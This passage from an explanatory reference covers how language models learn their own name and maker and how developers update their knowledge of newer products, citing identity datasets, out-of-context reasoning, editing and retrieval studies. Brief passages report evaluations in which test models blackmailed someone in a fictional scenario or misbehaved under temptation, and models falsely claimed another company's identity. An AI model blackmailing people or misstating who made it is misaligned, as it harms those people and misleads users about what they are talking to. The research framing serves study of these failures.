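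Small projects can do this with little work. The *custom identity* guide for nanochat, an open program for training chatbots, says that a nanochat model knows nothing about itself by default. It recommends writing a file of facts about the bot, having a language model turn them into dialogues, and mixing these into the SFT data. Developers can also use mrfakename's *identity*, a dataset of between 1,000 and 10,000 English conversations with placeholders for the developer's name and the model's.

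The Marin Community, whose contributors include developers from Open Athena and Stanford, has published a far larger set of 896,422 English conversations, totaling about 100 million tokens. The model's name in them is "Marin's Latest MoE", where MoE stands for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. Marin intends the conversations to be a small part of a pretraining mixture, so that a model would train on SFT-style examples before the SFT stage.

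Marin used another model, GLM-5.2, to write the users' questions in many styles, from formal requests to slang. The assistant's answers come from a short list of fixed texts. These are the main kinds:

| Subject | A typical question | What the answer teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Name | What should a citation call the model? | Marin's Latest MoE |
| Maker | Who trained it? | The Marin Community |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it now? | Developers from Open Athena, Stanford and other institutions |
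| Host | Did the company running this chat also build it? | Marin built it, and the host is unknown |
| False claim | Is it Gemini, from Google? | No, followed by the correct name and maker |
| Contributors | Does Nvidia's involvement make it an Nvidia model? | Nvidia contributed, but Marin trained it |
| Data from other models | Is it just a repackaged DeepSeek? | Some data derives from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, but this doesn't determine its identity |
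| Missing facts | When will it be released? | The answer is unknown, and the model shouldn't guess |

Marin teaches its model to acknowledge that it was trained on other models' data and still give its own name, whereas most developers accused of distillation would presumably prefer their models not to mention it. Marin's approach makes sense if training on data from DeepSeek can lead a model to call itself DeepSeek, as the fine-tuning experiments in the previous section suggest. But those experiments also showed that models pick up some names much more readily than others, and Marin hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without its identity conversations.

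Using "Latest" in the name let Marin prepare the data without knowing a version number, but the name will be wrong as soon as the next model comes out. Marin also acknowledges that a small fraction of the conversations are awkward or have answers that only loosely match the questions. In one example, a user asks how the model should introduce itself, and the answer gives only its maintainers.

A model trained on fixed answers about missing facts might also answer that its host is unknown when a system prompt identifies the host. The training examples would need to include some conversations where the prompt identifies the host and the model's answer names it.

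### Questions that the examples miss

Even a large set of examples can't include every question that depends on the model's identity. Suppose Northmoor trained Tansy 3 only on "Who made you?" and close English rewordings of it. Some other questions would be riskier:

| Question or request | Why the examples may not be enough |
|---|---|
| "Who's behind this chatbot?" | Probably covered, since the meaning and language are the same |
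| The same question in French | What a model learns in one language may not carry over, as with Tencent's Hy3 preview |
| "Are you Osprey?" | The model has never seen an example of rejecting a wrong name |
| "Is there a newer Tansy than you?" | The examples give a name but no information about the rest of the series |
| A program that records which model wrote it | Nobody has asked who the model is, and code in the corpus may contain "Osprey 4" many times |
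| A story in which the model introduces itself | The model may use a fictional character from the corpus |

Marin's data includes examples where the model rejects a wrong name, but both it and mrfakename's set are only in English. The questions would be easy to translate, though the answers might need more care because users could write a company's or model's name in several scripts.

Longer answers might also help a model handle new questions. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted a temptation to misbehave. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour on similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%. The experiment concerned ethics, so it is only weak evidence that "I am Tansy 3, which Northmoor trained partly on data from other models" might teach more than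 "I am Tansy 3".

### Learning from a description

Documents can cover much more than a set of questions and answers, but they describe the assistant from outside, so the model has to turn the description into behaviour. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues studied this ability in *Taken out of context* (2023) and called it out-of-context reasoning. It means using a fact from training that isn't in the prompt, whereas in-context reasoning uses a fact the prompt contains.

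The Pangolin experiment described at the start of this reference was part of their work. They wrote descriptions of seven invented chatbots, each with its own task. Aardvark, for example, responded to a country's name with that country's international calling code. They fine-tuned base models on the descriptions, without any examples of these seven chatbots at work. They then tested the models with prompts that gave a chatbot's name and a question for it, but didn't mention its task.

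Repeating a description did little to teach a model to act on it. After training on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-3 did the task in the chatbot's description in at most 6% of tests, compared with 2% before training. The researchers attribute that difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 different rewordings, accuracy rose to 17%. Larger models did better, and so did models that were also trained on examples of three other chatbots doing the tasks in their descriptions.

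Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but they were much worse at acting on them. A company that tests whether its model can describe Tansy 3 would therefore learn little about whether the model behaves like Tansy 3.

In a harder version, the prompt named only the chatbot's maker, an invented company called Latent. One set of documents stated that Latent had released Pangolin, and another stated that Pangolin answered in German, so the model had to combine the two facts. The best model succeeded in 9% of tests, averaged over all the chatbots.

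The question "Who are you?" gives the model even less information, since it contains neither the model's name nor its maker's. A system prompt or a few SFT examples would have to connect "you" to those names.

Word order in a document can matter too. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not become more likely to give Smith's name when completing a sentence about who the mayor was. Similarly, documents beginning "Tansy 3 is Northmoor's newest assistant" might not help a model complete "Northmoor's newest assistant is". Northmoor would need documents that state the facts in both orders.

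Another experiment addressed false or outdated descriptions, which are common in web text about AI models. The researchers invented two news outlets that gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For some chatbots, the data also included a description without a source. When these unsourced descriptions agreed with one outlet 75% of the time, the model recalled that outlet's description for 92% of the remaining chatbots. A few reliable examples might therefore teach a model to favour its maker's documentation over old forum posts. However, the model only had to recall the description in this test, not act on it.

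These results come from GPT-3 and the first LLaMA models, so the accuracies are out of date. But the distinction between recalling a description and acting on it also appears in work from 2026.

### Synthetic documents about the model

Anthropic now trains Claude on documents about Claude. Kutasov and colleagues had language models write stories about AIs that behave well and documents that discuss Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have. Training a test model on both lowered the rate at which it blackmailed someone in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards good answers.

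The researchers also compared documents with dialogues as ways of teaching facts about Claude. They converted each set of documents into conversations in which a user asked about the assistant's values and the assistant answered with the same information. Models trained on the documents did better on tests of factual recall and made up less information. The difference was small on open-ended questions.

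Their explanation is that a model learns most facts from documents during pretraining, and learns how to use them from conversations. If the assistant in a training conversation states unfamiliar facts about itself, the model might learn that the facts are true, or that the assistant makes things up. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, but the same reasoning would apply to product facts. Northmoor might therefore do better to put Tansy 3's specifications in documents and use conversations only to teach the model to answer as Tansy 3.

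In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted a short first-person comment into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token pretraining corpus. In each comment, the future assistant judges the preceding text by the rules of a constitution. A special token comes before each comment and later marks the assistant's turn in conversations, so the model links these values with the assistant's turn before it is trained on any chats.

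The researchers trained one 3-billion-parameter model with the comments throughout pretraining and another with the same comments only near the end. The first model followed the constitution more closely. It also made safer choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, with an advantage of about 19 percentage points, compared with 4 in a smaller pair of models trained on less text. However, the late comments were enough to make a model resist prompts designed to make it break its rules.

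The benefits also depended on post-training. Early documents can prepare a model to take on a character, but the model still needs later examples to adopt that character as the assistant. The main models were post-trained on 300,000 conversations written in the same character's voice, and the benefits shrank when the conversations didn't match the character.

Descriptions of other AIs can also have a large effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the score for misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9% in 6.9-billion-parameter models, although post-training weakened the effect.

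All three studies tested values and behaviour, and none measured whether a model gave the right name. A name may be chosen too late to include in pretraining. Anthropic can describe the character it wants years before a release, but Northmoor didn't choose the name Tansy 3 until June, when pretraining was probably already over. Northmoor could have put "Tansy" and "Northmoor" in the corpus from the beginning, but the version number would have to come from continued pretraining, SFT or the system prompt.

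### When examples contradict the documents

The studies above mostly combined documents with post-training that pointed the same way. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when the two conflict. They invented a trading world in which a model assigns ships to routes. Some models first had continued pretraining on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. (The researchers call this stage midtraining.)

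The models then learned the job from 8,192 examples. In the ambiguous version, the charter and the profit motive always led to the same choice, so only the documents could tell the model which one to follow. In the conflicting version, 164 of the examples, or 2%, showed a choice that fitted only the opposite motive. The test used new cases in which the two motives led to different choices:

| Motive in the documents | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that followed the documents |
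|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

The documents contained 190 million tokens, and the conflicting examples contained fewer than 100,000. After training on the conflicting examples, the model trained on the charter still recited the charter's rules, and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit, about as often as the model trained without those examples.

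If models learn names the way they learn motives, Northmoor should worry about a few stray answers from Osprey in its fine-tuning data. Tansy 3 could describe itself accurately in the third person and still introduce itself as Osprey. The experiment didn't test names, and a model might learn a one-word fact differently from a rule for making decisions. But checking the SFT examples for rivals' names would take much less work than writing millions of documents.

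Baines and colleagues also tested behaviour that the fine-tuning examples left out. The examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, and models followed those five almost perfectly with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gain was smaller when the documents only described those two rules without showing anyone following them. Documents may therefore help with questions about identity that the fine-tuning examples miss, but they don't seem to be a reliable substitute for examples.

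Anthropic's more encouraging result doesn't necessarily conflict with this one. Baines and colleagues agree that documents help when post-training fully specifies the desired behaviour. They also caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies, which publish few details.

### Models built on other models

Northmoor's identity training is fragile, which could be convenient for its customers. Suppose a legal publisher fine-tunes Tansy 3 on contracts and sells the result as Clauseworth. If the fine-tuning examples never mention a name, Clauseworth will probably keep calling itself Tansy 3. A few hundred examples with the new name might change that, if the result for motives also holds for names.

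Fine-tuning can also accidentally change the name a model uses for itself, as it did for some models that researchers trained on Claude's answers to everyday questions. The publisher's model could therefore give its parent's name, its new name or a third company's, depending on the parent model and who wrote the training examples.

Default prompts make the parent model's name more persistent. A developer who fine-tunes a Qwen model and leaves the default prompt in place tells the model, during training and again in every conversation, that it is Qwen. Replacing the line that names Qwen is the easiest correction, but it only works for users whose software includes the new prompt.

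### Pressure in conversation

A model may give the right name when asked directly and a wrong one after a longer or less direct conversation. *STEMMA* tested 16 models for this. One AI agent asked each model about its name, its maker or its maker's country, usually by hiding the question inside another task or a story. If the model avoided the question, the agent asked up to three increasingly direct follow-ups. Another agent judged each conversation. The first agent used each of 12 opening questions in ten conversations, for a total of 120 with most models and 90 with those that couldn't read images.

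The researchers calculated two failure rates:

$$\text{strict}=\frac{n_{\text{direct}}}{N}\qquad\text{lenient}=\frac{n_{\text{direct}}+n_{\text{indirect}}}{N}$$

N is the number of conversations. A direct failure is a plain, false first-person claim, such as "I was made by OpenAI" from a model that OpenAI didn't make. An indirect failure is a guess or a claim inside a story. If a model gave the right identity in 66 of 120 conversations, avoided the question in 12, made a direct false claim in 30 and an indirect one in 12, its strict rate would be 25% (30/120) and its lenient rate 35% (42/120).

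MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rates, at 82% strict and 96% lenient. Qwen3.5-Plus followed at 74% and 92%, then Step-3.5-Flash, from the Chinese company StepFun, at 66% and 81%. GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B had rates near zero.

Newer versions did much better in two model families. The strict rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. MiniMax's next version also improved, but less. The researchers suggest that the developers strengthened the models' identity training. That is plausible, but the test can't show what the developers changed.

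The lenient rate probably overstates the confusion. Some of the questions asked for a story or a deduction, and a model that names OpenAI as the culprit in a detective story hasn't necessarily mistaken itself for ChatGPT. The strict rate is better, but the researchers found that the judging agent inconsistently separated direct claims from indirect ones, and no person made the final decisions. The judge also compared answers with the model's exact version, so it may have counted some older names from the right family as failures.

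A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows its name either, because avoiding the question counts as a success. A model trained never to discuss its maker would have a rate of zero.

Most of the conversations began with a generic system prompt that called the model a helpful assistant and gave no name. The rates therefore measure how well post-training had taught the model its name, and a product with its name in the prompt might do much better. Repeating the conversations with one added line, such as "You are Kimi K2.5, made by Moonshot AI", would show how much of the problem the easiest method can solve.

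## How can a trained model's knowledge of products be brought up to date?

In the invented timeline, Osprey 5 replaced Osprey 4 in April, three months after Tansy 3's corpus ended. A user who asks Tansy 3 in September for the latest version of Osprey will probably get the answer "Osprey 4". To correct this, Northmoor has to teach the model that Osprey 5 exists and get it to give the new name by default, although its corpus contains far more text about the old one. The model must also keep its existing knowledge, including facts about Osprey 4, which many people will still be using.

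A model can hold a newer fact and still give an older one. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates stale recall, where a model's answer used to be correct, from confabulation, where it never was. In its example of stale recall, Llama 2 7B named Tuchel as the coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. The right answer was Luis Enrique, who took the job after the model's data ended in September 2022. But Tuchel had left at the end of 2020, long before the data ended.

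### Training on newer text

Northmoor could continue pretraining Tansy 3 on web pages from February to August, which would include reviews and manuals for Osprey 5. The main risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older knowledge because the same weights store many facts.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, simulated eleven years of such updates. They took 114 Common Crawl snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the earliest, and then updated it on each of the others in order. Some versions also practised replay, which means mixing older text into each update. If update number t uses B tokens and a share α of them comes from the newest month, each earlier month supplies

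$$\frac{(1-\alpha)B}{t-1}$$

tokens. In the larger runs, B was about 2.9 billion. With α at one half, the final update used about 1.5 billion tokens from July 2024 and 13 million from each of the 113 earlier months.

For comparison, the researchers retrained a model from scratch roughly every two years. The table shows how well each approach predicted web text, relative to a model trained from scratch on all the months. The numbers are differences in log perplexity, so lower is better, and a difference of 0.082 means perplexity is about 8.5% higher.

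| Approach | Text from the latest month learned | Text from earlier months |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | −0.011 | 0.082 |
| Half new text and half replay, with smaller weight changes over time | 0.016 | −0.002 |
| Equal amounts from every month so far, with smaller weight changes over time | 0.050 | −0.003 |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | 0.037 | −0.003 |

Training only on new text gave the best predictions for the current month and the worst for the past. When half of the training data was replayed older text, the model predicted older text almost as well as a retrained model did, and training it took 2.6 times less computation. It also predicted current text better, partly because a retrained model could be almost two years old when the next one replaced it.

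The results for software documentation are closer to the Osprey problem. Replay improved predictions of the manuals for NumPy, which dates from 1995, but worsened them for PyTorch, which came out in 2016. Li and colleagues explain that replay gives too much weight to pages from before PyTorch existed. Replay would also leave less room for pages about Osprey 5 and repeat old pages in which Osprey 4 is the latest version. Leaving out replay might damage the model's knowledge of older products, so no single mixture suits every product. The test also measured how well models predicted manuals, not whether they recommended the right version.

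### What one update gains and loses

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, gave six existing open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a single update. Their main dataset contained 6 billion tokens of educational web text that Common Crawl had collected after the models' cutoffs. One machine with eight graphics processors was enough for each run. The researchers then asked true-or-false questions based on news articles. These are the results for four of the models on events after their cutoffs:

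| Model | Wrong before the update, right after it | Right before, wrong after | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 25.3% | 13.1% | +12.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.1% | 13.2% | +4.9 points |
| OLMo 2 1B | 21.5% | 16.7% | +4.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 11.8% | −1.1 points |

Models that gained more answers also lost more. Across 191 pairs of gains and losses from different models and settings, the best-fitting line was

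$$f=0.60a+0.025$$

where a is the share of answers that became right and f is the share that became wrong. If 20% of answers became right, 14.5% would become wrong, for a net gain of 5.5 points. An update that corrected fewer than about 6% of the answers would do more harm than good.

The line probably overstates how much the models forgot. A model that guessed on true-or-false questions before and after an update would, by chance, change 25% of its answers from wrong to right and another 25% from right to wrong. Average scores on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original, and five of the six models improved even on news from before their cutoffs. Öncel and colleagues attribute this mainly to old pages in the new crawls. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses had never appeared in an earlier crawl, so the update included a kind of replay. The same old pages could also strengthen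 "Osprey 4".

It is less clear how much the models learned about new events. The researchers wrote extra questions from pages published after the last training text. Scores on these questions still rose by 0.028 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 on the original questions about events after the cutoff. The researchers take this as evidence that the models hadn't just memorized articles. But it also suggests that much of the gain came from better background knowledge or better guessing, which wouldn't be enough for Tansy 3 to learn that Osprey 5 exists.

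A broader set of 40 billion tokens did better than the 6 billion in only one of three models, and performance levelled off within the first third of training. The gains persisted after SFT in both models the researchers post-trained. Preference training then added to the gain in OLMo 2 7B but slightly reduced it in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers recommend updating the base model before SFT, so Northmoor would have to repeat its post-training, including the examples that teach Tansy 3 its name.

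### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing tries to change one fact without training on billions of tokens. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from 2022. To develop it, researchers disrupted a model's processing of a subject, such as the name of a product, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brought back the correct answer, that layer probably helped to recall the fact.

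ROME then treats a weight matrix W in one of these layers as a lookup table. The matrix receives a vector k that represents the subject and returns Wk, which later layers use to produce the answer. To make it return a new vector v instead, a simplified version of the edit is

$$W'=W+\frac{(v-Wk)k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

For the input k, the new output is exactly v. For a different input j, the output changes by the change for k multiplied by (k·j)/(k·k). If k is (1, 0) and j is (0.6, 0.8), the output for j changes by 60% as much as the output for k. If j is (0, 1), its output doesn't change. The full method also adjusts the edit to protect other facts.

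This arithmetic suggests why related facts often don't change along with the edited one. After an edit, Tansy 3 might complete "The latest version of Osprey is" correctly, but the question "What replaced Osprey 4?" or a program that contains the model's name could produce a vector that barely overlaps with k. An edit with a wider reach might affect those cases but also change facts that should stay the same, such as Osprey 4's launch date. The edit also supplies only Osprey 5's name, not its price or abilities. Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects, and *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) aims to predict them from how entangled a model's representations of different facts are.

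Even the edited fact may not appear in ordinary answers. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual editing tests with a more realistic one. The usual tests often feed a model the earlier tokens of the correct answer as it writes, which a real user wouldn't do. These are the success rates for one chat model on a set of questions called QAEdit:

| Method | Usual test | Realistic test | Realistic test with the question reworded |
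|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 41.1% |
| MEMIT, an extension of ROME for many facts | 92.9% | 55.2% | 45.0% |
| MEND, which uses a trained network to choose the weight changes | 94.2% | 33.3% | 32.8% |
| A simple form of fine-tuning | 100% | 61.1% | 56.0% |

The researchers applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model, so the results don't show what happens after hundreds of edits. Fine-tuning did slightly better than the specialised methods in the realistic test, which weakens the case for using them. For Northmoor, one edit about Osprey would take little work, but finding and testing every related fact might take more.

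### Supplying the fact in the prompt

Northmoor could instead add "Osprey 5 replaced Osprey 4 in April" to the system prompt. This would supply the fact, but Tansy 3's default answer without that line would stay the same. A prompt also can't hold every product. At 20 tokens each, facts about 10,000 products would add 200,000 tokens to every conversation. Developers therefore often use retrieval, in which software searches for relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. When the model decides whether to search, it may not search, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the PyTorch tasks described earlier.

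A new fact supplied in the prompt contradicts what the model learned. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which studies such conflicts in generated code, describes a simple test of how a model responds. Researchers ask the model a question by itself to find the learned answer, then ask it again alongside text that contradicts that answer. They record whether the model gives the learned answer, the supplied one, or something else.

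When a single source in the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, the model usually follows the source. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models did so in 94% to 100% of cases, and the rate was only slightly lower at high certainty than at low certainty. The paper also cites an earlier study of six models in which adding even an irrelevant passage made models abandon a learned answer more than 60% of the time. So models may follow new product pages partly because any text in the prompt weakens the influence of their training, not because the pages are identified as newer.

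Other work suggests that product versions may be harder to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text was least persuasive for facts that change over time, and that whether a fact changes predicted how persuasive the text was better than the fact's popularity did. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that models rely on memory for well-known facts and on supplied text when they are unsure. These studies used different models and measures, so they don't necessarily contradict the high rates for a single source. But a famous product with a new version, like Osprey, is both well known and changing, and the studies associate these features with models being harder to correct.

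A search can also return pages that disagree, such as an announcement of Osprey 5 and two old reviews that call Osprey 4 the latest. According to *MillStone* (2025), a 2024 study found that models readily accept outside evidence but prefer evidence that agrees with what they have already learned, which would favour the reviews. Order matters too. The 2024 study found that larger models favoured later evidence, but *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a consistent bias toward earlier evidence in seven models. Removing outdated pages from the search results, or at least adding dates, seems safer than relying on the order of the pages.

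### Getting a model to use its newest facts

Even if Northmoor's continued pretraining gives Tansy 3 some knowledge of Osprey 5, the model might still answer "Osprey 4" because more of its training text supports that name. A 2024 experiment suggests that fine-tuning could change this default.

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables. Each question had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 70B's pretraining data ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched those for 2019. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 5,000 questions with the answers for 2022. They chose questions the model could already answer to some extent when the prompt gave the year, because they wanted to bring out existing knowledge rather than teach new facts.

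They scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, from 0 to 100:

| Version of Llama 2 70B | Score for 2022 answers | Best match with any year |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| With the year 2022 and five examples in the prompt | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned to use the latest year it knew for each question | 25.7 | 57.9 |

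The prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning, but the model fine-tuned to 2022 gave answers for that year by default, without a date in the question. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, and the improvement was no larger for test questions that resembled the training ones. Fine-tuning on answers from random years generally didn't move the model toward recent ones. These results are good evidence that fine-tuning to 2022 brought out facts the model had already learned. But 27.9 is a low score, and the model may never have learned many of the 2022 answers.

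A newer study tried to count the cases in which a model has the newer fact but gives the older one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, define this conflict by two conditions:

$$P(\text{old}\mid q)>P(\text{new}\mid q)\qquad P(\text{new}\mid q,\text{date})>P(\text{old}\mid q,\text{date})$$

Tansy 3 would meet both conditions if it favoured "Osprey 4" for the plain question but "Osprey 5" when the question began "As of September". The formal definition requires a wide margin in the second condition. The researchers tested four base models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, including company chief executives and heads of state. Of the records for which a model could produce the newer name, 4.1% to 10.3% showed the conflict.

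Llama 3.1 8B favoured the older name in about 4,700 records, but only 596 of them, or about one in eight, met the conditions. In many of the rest, the model may not have learned the newer name, or may have learned it too weakly for it to be recovered. Hossain and colleagues compared only two names per record, and every model favoured the older one 53% to 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

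In the cases of conflict, putting a short date such as "In 2024:" before the question recovered the newer name 61% to 81% of the time. This rate is high partly because the researchers had picked cases where a dated question already worked. A more useful comparison is with an instruction to give the most current, up-to-date fact, which recovered only 15% to 42% of the same cases. Asking Tansy 3 for "the latest version" may therefore help less than telling it the date.

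The form of the question also affects which answer a model gives. *ViAdminShift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often picked the current answer in multiple-choice tests but gave an outdated one when they had to answer in their own words. A developer who checks an update only with multiple-choice questions could conclude that it worked while users still get the old answer.

### How far a prompt can move the date back

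Researchers have also tried to make models answer as if their knowledge ended earlier than it does, in order to test forecasting fairly. A model trained on accounts of an event can't really predict it. These experiments are relevant to product updates because they show whether a prompt changes only the fact a model states or also what the model infers from that fact.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) prompted GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 405B to assume an earlier cutoff and tested them on three sets of questions. The prompts worked about 82.5% of the time on direct facts, such as who was the American president in 2022, and about 70.0% of the time on word meanings. For example, with a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.

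The success rate was only 19.2% when the later event merely influenced the answer. With a cutoff of 2018, a model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them. An answer of 2021, the year the Games took place, would show that the model was still using later knowledge. Models trained to reason before answering did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them, and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%.

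In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o restate its assumed cutoff before answering. This raised its rate of correct answers on a filtered version of the indirect questions from 50.5% to 64.6%. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the extra reasoning brought up later events. They also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events had ever happened, while setting its cutoff at or before each event. The model could date them all correctly without a cutoff, but the basic prompt worked only 72% of the time. Having the model restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it raised the rate to 89.5%.

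These prompts hide facts, whereas a line about Osprey 5 would add one. If the same limit applies, the line would usually correct the answer to "What is the latest Osprey?" but might not affect related advice. When asked to compare assistants for a hospital, Tansy 3 could still base its answer on Osprey 4's weaknesses, even if Osprey 5 had fixed them. Supplying Osprey 5's full specifications, or asking the model to restate the relevant facts first, might reduce the problem, but neither has been tested directly here.

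### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they cost Northmoor and in what they do to the answer Tansy 3 gives by default:

| Method | Cost | How long it lasts | Effect on the default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | High: billions of tokens, then repeated post-training | Until the facts change again | Adds new facts and can change the default, although older text may still outweigh them |
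| Knowledge editing | Low for each fact, but related facts need their own edits and tests | Until another edit or later training changes the same weights | Changes it for questions close to the edited one, with uneven success |
| Fine-tuning to a target year | Moderate: thousands of examples with dated answers | Becomes outdated as the target year passes | Changes it, but mainly brings out facts the model already has |
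| Date in the prompt | Almost nothing | One conversation | Leaves it unchanged, but can bring out a newer fact the model already has |
| Retrieval or a product fact in the prompt | Extra text in each conversation, and upkeep of the source | One conversation, but staff can correct the source the same day | Leaves it unchanged and adds the fact from outside |

Putting the date in the prompt or fine-tuning Tansy 3 to a target year wouldn't help with Osprey 5 at first, because the model has learned nothing about it. For Tansy 3's release in September, Northmoor would probably do best to use retrieval from a maintained product list, with the current date in the prompt. If Northmoor later continued pretraining the model on text about Osprey 5, fine-tuning on dated answers could help make the new name the default. The model would still need retrieval for products released after that update.

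The evidence for choosing between methods comes from different tasks, since the studies used news, office-holders, Wikipedia tables and software manuals. A direct comparison would apply every method to the same model and the same set of replaced products. Each updated model would then be tested on naming the latest version in its own words, giving related advice and code, and still answering questions about the older products correctly.
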